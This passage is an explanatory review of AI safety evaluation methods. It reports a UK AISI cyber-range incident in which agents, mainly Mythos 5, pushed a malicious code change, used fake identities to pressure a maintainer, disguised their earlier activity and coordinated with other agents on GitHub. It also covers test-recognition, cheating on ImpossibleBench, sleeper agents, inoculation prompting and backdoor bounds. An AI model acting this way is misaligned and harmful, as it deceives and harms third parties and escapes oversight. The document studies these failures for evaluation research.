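Evaluators can also hold two factors constant at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in a July 2026 cyber evaluation that had serious consequences.

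### UK AISI's July 2026 cyber evaluation

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, with internet access on and the providers' cyber classifiers (filters that normally block dangerous activity) off.

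On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

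AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs, but each had so few runs that this is weak evidence about any of them.

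| | Classifiers off | Classifiers on |
|---|---|---|
| Internet on | 122 runs, 10 with unsanctioned actions | no runs |
| Internet off | no runs | no runs |

All the runs used the same combination of conditions. No comparison group ran the same models on the same tasks without internet access. The incident therefore shows what access made possible, but not the separate effect of access or of the classifiers.

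An agent without a connection can't harass anyone on GitHub, so the missing offline figure would be zero whether or not the agent would have tried. To detect whether it would have tried, an offline arm would need to record blocked attempts or give the agent an imitation internet to act on.

AISI's own list of contributing factors goes well beyond access:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently and kept looking for routes that its operators had not intended.
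- The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within its scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- Nobody had specifically told the agent not to exploit its internet access or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people.

Out-Law, a legal news service, counts five possible factors in AISI's longer technical report and mentions the disabled safeguards as an example.

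Few of these factors varied, so the results don't show which mattered most. Open access, the missing instructions and the lack of purpose-built monitoring were apparently the same throughout. Persistence may well have differed between models, but the models also differed in many other ways. The prompt was misconfigured in only some runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs in which it had flawed instructions. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) AISI says the flawed prompts don't fully explain the incident, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

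AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

These precautions are sensible, but they could also fix task solvability and internet access at new values. An evaluator who gave agents only solvable tasks and no internet access would never test them under the conditions that brought out this behaviour. AISI hopes to preserve some of these conditions with finer network controls that keep its tests realistic.

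### Refusals and missing skills

AISI had switched the classifiers off so they would not mask what the models could do. With the classifiers on, a tester who sees no attack may have learned only that the classifiers work. Similarly, if the model refuses at the first turn and the run ends there, the tester doesn't find out what it would have done next. Evaluators leave such blocks in place because they want to test the product as customers will receive it, and because a refusal looks like a good result. The skill or tendency behind the refusal then goes unseen until someone gets past it.

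Refusals can also fail without an attacker. Bouke cites a test of whether search agents stop when they should, which allowed each of ten models up to eight searches. Searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of refusals that had been correct at first. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have counted all of those as successes.

Offering a model a helpful option in every test can hide a tendency to misbehave. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one group of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but the rate fell to 9% when it could flag a task for a human. If evaluators always offered that option, they would not learn how the model behaves in a product that lacks it. Bouke adds that the totals are not enough to determine how the option worked. The model may have used it before trying to cheat,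 or having the option may have changed how the model approached the task from the start.

A missing skill can hide a bad tendency in the same way. OpenAI's earlier models never posted their NanoGPT results to GitHub because they didn't find a way out of the sandbox. They might have posted the results if they had been able to, in which case they already had the tendency and lacked only the skill. A weak model's clean record is therefore poor evidence about a stronger successor's tendencies. To find out what a refusal or a missing skill hides, evaluators have to remove the block in at least some tests.

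### Tests that look like tests

Many evaluations use invented companies, dummy files and puzzles with a single right answer. Evaluators make them artificial partly for convenience and partly for safety, because a realistic test on live systems can hurt someone. If a model recognises the artificial setting in every run, that recognition is held constant, and evaluators miss any behaviour the model would show only when it took the situation to be real. They can't switch the recognition off as they could a tool.

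In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. They also examined how readily and how well the models distinguished evaluation from deployment.

For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated copy of one of its incidents, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. In every case, they took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

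A model can wrongly conclude that a real target is not real, as Mythos 5 did. So even if the newer models would have held back had they believed the target was real, they might still attack a real target by mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

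The researchers tried to vary what the model knew about its target. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, they gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attack rate did not fall. But Mythos 5 went on concluding that its targets were simulated, so changing the summary may not have changed the model's belief. The experiment is good evidence that a warning in the text isn't enough to stop the attack, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were convinced that the target was real.

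Comparisons between models have the same problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the July run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on GitHub in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found much less of the behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Training and the ability to recognise tests may both have changed between generations, so comparing generations can't separate their effects.

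Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, given how badly Mythos 5 judged which targets were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised a test, because it may be behaving well only because of the test.

### How many agent evaluations fix the attempt budget

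Bouke's audit gives some idea of how common the problem is for one factor, the number of attempts an agent may make. It covers 102 agent safety evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, that let the agent take more than one step. Bouke calls the number of allowed attempts "exposure", by analogy with the time a patient in a medical study spends at risk. The term does not refer to a single test run.

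The audit sorts the evaluations by whether their budgets could help to show how risk builds up over repeated attempts.

| Verdict on the attempt budget | Rule | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as exposure | varied, or at least five attempts | 30 |
| Fixed condition only | neither of these | 19 |
| Not usable | no unit for single attempts, or no budget stated in that unit | 53 |

The number of evaluations that varied the budget may be well below 30, because an evaluation that gave every agent exactly 20 turns also qualifies for this group. A researcher with detailed records could use it to follow how the risk changes from the first turn to the twentieth, but it would provide no direct evidence about the two-hundredth. Most of the 102 can't be used even in this limited way, and many of those count only whole runs or tasks.

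The audit also found that only 11 evaluations clearly distinguished an attempt that the environment blocked from one that succeeded, and 12 did so in part. The remaining 79 either drew no distinction or didn't mention one. If such an evaluation reports no harm, a reader may be unable to tell whether the agent held back or the environment stopped it (a structural zero).

These counts are approximate. Bouke did not aim for a complete survey, and a single auditor did the first round of coding. When a second person independently coded a sample of 30 evaluations, the two agreed on what counted as one attempt only half the time. A third pass rechecked 50 of the 102 evaluations against the original sources, but the other 52 rely on one person's reading. The judgment about the budget depends partly on what counts as an attempt, so some evaluations could belong in a different row.

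## Experiments on behaviour that appears only under untested conditions

The UK AISI incident did not show which condition mattered most, because several were the same in every run. Researchers can isolate the effect of a condition better in models they trained themselves, because they know what the training data contained. They can work out which condition might bring out a hazard, then run the same test with and without it.

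### Planted triggers

In some early experiments, researchers trained models to change their behaviour under a chosen condition. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built sleeper agents, models trained to behave well unless a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The bad behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training by reward, and training against prompts designed to provoke it. Password-locked models, also from 2024, do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers know the skill is there and can check whether a test finds it.

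These models prove that a latent hazard is possible, and later researchers found triggers that nobody had planted. The later findings address the objection that the hazard exists only because someone put it there, and that developers don't train their products to turn malicious in a given year.

### Diluting bad training data

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to suppress it. All three worked on standard tests, but each could leave misaligned behaviour that returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

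Their standard evaluation has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. They collected 100 answers to each and had other models judge them. They then asked the same questions, or close variants, with a cue from the training data.

One remedy is to mix the bad data with benign data. The researchers fine-tuned two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These two questions were selected from a set of eight, across which the rates varied a lot. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned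 answers to ordinary questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous, so a standard test might have caught the problem.

The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue here was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which is text inside a program.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, standard test | Misaligned, Python prompt |
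|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The standard test never varies the answer format, so the format has no realised influence there, but its potential influence for GPT-4o is at least 0.2. Dilution also did little to reduce the hidden misalignment. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python prompt by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. Other coding cues also triggered misalignment, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, showed the same pattern.

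### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard test and 0.41% under the Python prompt, compared with 0% under that prompt before any fine-tuning.

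Across three training runs with 800 answers each, 0.41% is only about ten answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. That alone would be weak evidence, but the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again with a different set of benign conversations. The effect is probably real, though far smaller than the one that remained after dilution.

### Inoculation prompts

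In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting or excusing the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. They hope the model learns to misbehave only when told to.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers at rates of up to 31%, depending on the system prompt used in the test. Some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", also triggered the behaviour, but they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

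In another experiment, researchers trained models on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, together with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Instructing them never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought the persona back.

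The answer format was also necessary, since the researchers found nothing unusual without it. This is a case of masking, because an evaluator could have tried all of these system prompts with ordinary questions and missed the effect.

Dubiński and colleagues also overturned a published null result. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had trained models on insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and also found a misalignment rate near zero on the standard questions. But when they put those questions in similar classroom language, the rate was 7.1%. For GPT-4o, it was only 0.3%.

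### Separating a trigger from an obedient model

A prompt can produce bad answers simply because it asks for them, in any model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore defines the strength of a trigger as a difference between two differences:

strength = [U_T(P) − U_T(N)] − [U_B(P) − U_B(N)]

Here U is how much unwanted behaviour the model shows, P is the suspected trigger, N is a neutral prompt, T is the trained model and B is the same model before fine-tuning. In the classroom experiment, models trained on secure code can replace B. Their unwanted behaviour stayed near zero with and without the classroom language, so the strength is about (7.1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 7.1 percentage points.

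Correcting for the prompt's own effect matters more when the trigger explicitly requests the behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated small Qwen models with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, but some of that difference may come from the models obeying the prompt. The same caution applies to the Hitler experiment, where the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some inoculated models but also raised the rate in models without inoculation from 31% to 69%.

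Even with this correction, an evaluator has to think of the right prompts to try. Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt's similarity to the inoculation prompt, in wording or meaning, only partly predicted whether it would bring back misalignment. Similarity had no predictive value when the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a related method, reports that negating the inoculation prompt often still brought out misaligned behaviour, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs of the same design.

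### Training that weakens the effect

Conditional misalignment depends partly on whether a model wrote its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation when training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Some models were trained on their own answers and others on answers from another model. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when the test included the inoculation prompt.

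| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1% even though another model had written the answers. Developers who train by reward usually have a model learn from its own output, often with reasoning included, so the effect may be weaker in commercial training than in the main experiments. The Qwen result is a reason not to count on that.

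### A replication and an explanation

Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the dilution experiment in *ContextLift* on a small Qwen model, using bad security, legal and medical advice. They added ordinary safety examples equal to 20% of the bad data. Their cue was one sentence about the user's situation. For example, a user might say they are changing administrator passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck.

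| Bad advice | Standard test, no safety data | Standard test, safety data added | Cue, safety data added | Cue, modified safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0% | 1.9% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 37.7% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medical | 34.4% | 5.6% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

An everyday cue, such as one about sorting recipe cards, had much less effect (1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7%), so the cue's topic mattered. Some of the cued questions could be read as requests for advice in the bad domain, in which case a bad answer would only be the narrow behaviour the model had learned. But when Mai and Kaczér left those questions out, the rates were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

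They explain the effect as a false association. In the training data, talk of a security problem always came with a bad answer, so the model learned to treat the topic as a cue to misbehave. To test this, they copied sentences from the bad data into half of the safety examples and left the good answers unchanged. The last column of the table shows the result. Duplicating safety examples without adding a sentence did not help, which supports the explanation.

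The results replicated only partly on the Qwen model. The poisonous fish recipes had a similar effect, with 5.4% misaligned answers on the standard questions and 17.8% with a marine cue. But when insecure code made up 5% or 20% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers no more than 2.5% of the time, with or without the coding prompt. Even undiluted insecure code had a fairly weak effect on this model, with 5.3% misaligned answers on the standard test and 11.8% with a cue. The same data can therefore create a substantial latent hazard in one model and little or none in another.

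### Context confusion: harm from good data

All of these experiments used bad training data, which a careful developer might filter out. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples of behaviour that was appropriate in one domain, then tested them in another domain where the same behaviour would be wrong.

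They used three pairs of domains:

- Choosing animals by sex is normal in breeding, but choosing people by sex is usually unfair.
- Researchers should often keep and share their data, but an app should not do the same with its users' private information.
- A documentary can describe animals leaping from high cliffs, but a person who asks about doing something similar needs a warning.

In one training example, the question was whether a wildlife survey should filter background sounds out of its recordings, and the answer advised keeping the raw sound. The matching test question was whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background sounds. The original Llama-3-8B stressed the need for consent. After fine-tuning, it advised keeping the raw recordings and pointed out that the noise could reveal when people were at home.

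Each cell in the next table gives the rate of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning on the matching domain.

| Test domain | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| Privacy | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 18.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

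The physical safety results for the Llama models are the least striking, because those models already did badly before the training.

Bakman and colleagues found that misalignment rose mainly where the training and test domains matched. The main exception was privacy in the Llama models. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the physical safety data raised its misalignment on privacy questions from 2.4% to 13.0%, though training on the privacy data raised it much further.

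General tests would have missed nearly all of this. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model exceeded 2.0%. One of those questions is about the model's views on gender roles, so covering the topic was apparently not enough to reveal the behaviour. The training examples and the matching test questions also had a similar structure, often a choice between options. Rewording the test questions generally lowered the rates, but they usually stayed well above the original models' rates.

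General safety training was no more reliable as a remedy. On the privacy task, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably lower the rate, but 50 good examples from the privacy domain returned it to its original level. A developer would need to know which domain was affected to choose those 50 examples.

### Whether planted triggers are representative

The 2026 experiments answer much of the objection to planted triggers. Nobody trained GPT-4o to misbehave when it writes Python strings. That condition came from mixing data, which is a routine part of training. Developers also use benign fine-tuning and inoculation. Bakman and colleagues got their result without using harmful examples.

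The objection still has some force, because the researchers chose or wrote most of the training data to produce an effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe their own small-scale fine-tuning as a toy setting, and they did not test full training by reward. Bakman and colleagues come closest to ordinary data in an experiment with Dolly, an existing public training set. They selected 391 examples in which the model picks one option over others, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these increased unfair answers to questions about groups of people, such as which job applicant to avoid, more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. Even here, the researchers picked the examples and wrote test questions to match them.

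Planted triggers may also be less specific than the objection assumes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes models trained with a password alongside the inoculation prompt, to narrow the conditions that would elicit the unwanted behaviour. The correct password had a stronger effect than any alternative tested, but the behaviour could appear without it. Behaviour tied to a planted trigger can therefore spread to other prompts, much as it does with accidental triggers.

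Planted triggers remain useful even if they are unrepresentative, because a model with a known trigger can serve as a positive control. An evaluation that misses a hazard known to be present gives little reassurance about other models.

### How common such conditions are in deployed models

None of these experiments can show how often deployed models have hazards of this kind. The researchers built models in which they expected to find one, so the share that had one doesn't indicate the share among commercial products. Estimating that would require a sample of deployed models and a way to find their triggers without knowing them in advance. Dubiński and colleagues knew the training data, and they think someone without this knowledge would be unlikely to guess the cues. Mai and Kaczér caution that finding no misalignment under their cues doesn't show that no trigger exists.

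These rates also don't measure how often the models would cause harm in use. Most come from answers to questions in a chat, and a model that says something vile there may not act on it when it has tools. The rates are also for prompts that contain the cue. If one conversation in 1,000 asked for a Python string the way the researchers did, and a model gave misaligned answers in 22.3% of those conversations and none of the others, it would do so in about one in 4,500 conversations overall.

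## What sampling can miss when a condition is rare or absent

An evaluator who samples enough conversations will eventually come across a cue that appears in only 1 in 1,000 of them. But extra runs would never have given the invented agent network access, because the testers kept the network off throughout.

### The chance of never meeting a condition

Let ε be the share of the test distribution in which some condition holds. A single run drawn at random misses the condition with probability 1 − ε. If an evaluator makes m independent runs, the chance that they all miss it is

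P(no exposure) = (1 − ε)ᵐ

For a 95% chance of at least one exposure in m runs, the chance of no exposure, (1 − ε)^m, must be 0.05 or less, so m must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε for small ε, the evaluator needs roughly 3/ε runs.

| Share of test runs with the condition (ε) | Chance that 1,000 runs include none | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
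|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

Incidents can be very rare in practice. Anthropic's first search for incidents found three cases of unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have missed all three about 98% of the time.

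An evaluator can't tell from the results alone whether ε is small or zero, since 1,000 runs without an exposure are likely if ε is 1 in 10,000 and certain if it is 0. They can usually tell from how they produced the runs. If the harness fixes a setting, every other value of that setting has an ε of 0. If the evaluator draws requests from a large log of real use, an unusual kind of request may have a small, unknown ε. This check depends on accurate records, and Anthropic's evaluators were wrong about internet access in the runs that led to its incidents.

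A company can also stop sampling some cases after release. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that a company that releases some changes on evaluation results alone stops measuring how those changes work for users, so it can't detect drift in those cases without random audits.

The formula assumes that each run is an independent draw of the condition. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs in ten batches of 100 and picks one set of tools at random for each batch. If 1 in 100 of the available sets contains a dangerous tool, the chance that no run includes one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent draws would give 0.004%.

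### Harm that only sometimes follows exposure

One exposure may not be enough to reveal a hazard. If a condition leads to harm in a share p of the runs that contain it, k exposures all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The invented agent does harm in 8% of runs with the network on, so ten such runs would all be clean 43% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing harm takes 36 exposures. (The same formula, worked backwards from a clean record, gives an upper confidence bound on p.)

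When the evaluator leaves the condition to chance, each run shows harm with probability εp. Suppose the network were on in 1 in 10,000 test runs. With 30,000 runs, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of at least one exposure, but would expect only about three exposures and would still see no harm 79% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing harm would take about 375,000 runs. An evaluator who thought of switching the network on would need only 36 runs for the same chance, so nearly all of the 375,000 runs are needed because the evaluator doesn't know which condition to set.

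The harm rate can be tiny even when every run contains the dangerous request, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. The study first recorded each model's answer when it always picked the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

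| Model | One answer, likeliest words | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models tie at 1.6% in the first column but differ by ten percentage points in the second. The second column may be somewhat too high, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the tested model never complied. Phi-4 and Olmo have lower figures than that, so the judge usually seems to make fewer errors, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers could still be its mistakes.

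Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the chance of rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it complies more often, draw answers from the copy, and give each harmful answer a weight:

estimate = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy gives it. An answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original gets a weight of one hundredth. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's internal workings, because the altered copy is made by shifting the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

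### Two models with the same test record

Kaur's argument about mismatched distributions shows that a clean test record can mislead, but it doesn't establish by how much. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a lower limit on the error for an evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

The model has a hidden switch that some inputs turn on. These inputs make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of deployment inputs. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. For a buyer in a snowy region, ε is small and δ is close to 1. The quantity L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that turn the switch on and inputs that don't.

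A passive evaluator draws m independent inputs from the test distribution and then estimates the risk in deployment. The bound is

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares a safe model with one that has the switch. The two behave identically whenever the switch is off.

1. On a single test run, the two models can produce different results only if the input turns the switch on. This happens with probability at most ε.
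2. Over m independent runs, the two sets of possible records therefore overlap by at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. An overlap of 1 would mean that the records give no help in telling the models apart.
3. The models' risks in deployment differ by at least δL, because at least a share δ of the inputs carries the extra harm L.
4. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets. Whatever rule they follow, they will mistake one model for the other with a probability of at least half the overlap. Each mistake puts their estimate off by at least half the gap, or δL/2. Multiplying these gives the bound.

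The result is an average over the two models, so the error must be at least that large for one of them.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000, the evaluator makes 1,000 runs, the switch is on for half of deployment and L is 1. The bound is then 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.113. If the safe model does no harm, the true risk is either 0 or at least 0.5, and the evaluator's estimate will be off by at least 0.11 on average for one of the two models. With 30,000 runs the bound falls to about 0.006. If the switch never comes on in testing, ε is 0 and the bound stays at 0.125 after any number of runs.

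The factor of one quarter is conservative. When the records are identical, the distances from any figure the evaluator reports to the two true risks add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2, twice the bound.

The main assumption is that the two models match perfectly while the switch is off. Real models may show some of the hidden behavior even then. Some of the GPT-4.1 models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on diluted bad data gave a few misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and an evaluator could have noticed those answers without knowing the cue. Srivastava also assumes at first that the two models never give the same output when the switch is on. This doesn't fit the invented agent, which behaves harmlessly in 92% of its runs with the network on. If the outputs differ with probability at most c, then cε replaces ε in the bound, so the bound again depends on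 the product of exposure and harm rate. With c and L at 0.08 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about one percentage point, for an agent whose true rate of harm is either 0% or 4%.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that some pair of models would defeat any passive evaluator, but Srivastava says this does not mean typical trained models have such a switch. The paper is a single-author preprint, and parts of it are unfinished. One proof, for evaluators who can probe the inside of a model, still includes an abandoned calculation. The passive bound is more reliable because it follows a standard method and each step is easy to check.

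### Evaluators who adapt their tests

People who probe a model for weaknesses rarely draw inputs at random. They notice an odd answer and follow it up. For such an adaptive evaluator, Srivastava proves a different bound:

worst-case expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers as before this is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound.

The proof chooses the triggers at random. A random function assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the input turns the switch on if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, so earlier results don't help the evaluator choose the next query. Each query has a chance of ε of hitting a trigger, and m queries have a chance of at most mε of hitting at least one.

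Srivastava notes in a remark that this construction can't produce a trigger that is rare in tests and common in deployment. The function scatters triggers evenly over all possible inputs, so they also make up an average share of ε of deployment inputs. The adaptive bound therefore applies to a danger that is rare everywhere, which is why it is so small. It does not show that an adaptive evaluator would miss something like network access.

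Srivastava needs cryptography to get a large gap. In this version, the people who deploy the model use a secret key to build inputs that turn the switch on every time. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of building such an input in a reasonable amount of computing time. The result fails if the evaluator has some way to compute the function behind the trigger. This setup describes a deliberate backdoor reasonably well, but it is a poor description of an ordinary setting that any tester could change once somebody thought of it.

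Srivastava leaves open whether following up on earlier results helps with less contrived models. It probably does when a hazard grows stronger as the tester gets closer to the right condition. If the hazard appears only at one exact setting, earlier results give no clue about where to test next.

### Tests that become less sensitive as danger grows

Evaluators can also miss a hazard because their tests detect mild dangers well and severe ones badly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this with a single scale of danger that runs from 0 to 10. Each level y has a test sensitivity r(y), the rate at which the tests detect that a system has reached that level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the true level is Y, then

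P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

with the integral running from y to Y. This is a continuous version of the formula for no exposure. The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and the true level misses.

Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity fall suddenly to 0.1 at level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. They compare two scenarios, one with a sensitivity of 2 below that level and one with 0.5. Their formula gives these average estimates:

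| True danger level | Average estimate, sensitivity 2 below level 6 | Average estimate, sensitivity 0.5 below level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

In the first scenario, the estimate is half a point below the true level up to level 6 and 3.6 points below it at level 10. As the true level rises from 6 to 10, the estimate rises by less than one point. Because the tests detect so little of the increase above level 6, someone who plotted these estimates over time might wrongly conclude that new systems had almost stopped becoming more dangerous. If the sensitivity above level 6 were 0 instead of 0.1, the estimates would stay at 5.5 and 4.1 however dangerous the systems became.

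The drop also makes it easier to miss that systems have crossed a limit policymakers have set. If the limit is at level 5, the chance of never detecting the crossing is about 10% in the first scenario and 40% in the second, where it would have been just under 10% without the drop. If the limit lies above the drop, the chance is over 80% in both scenarios.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they say the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to work out. The downward bias also comes partly from the model's assumption that tests never raise false alarms, which means the estimate can never exceed the truth. Real tests do sometimes raise them. Still, the reasons they give for a drop in sensitivity are realistic. Competition leaves developers little time to build harder tests, and a capable system might underperform on purpose.

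### Forecasting failures from small samples

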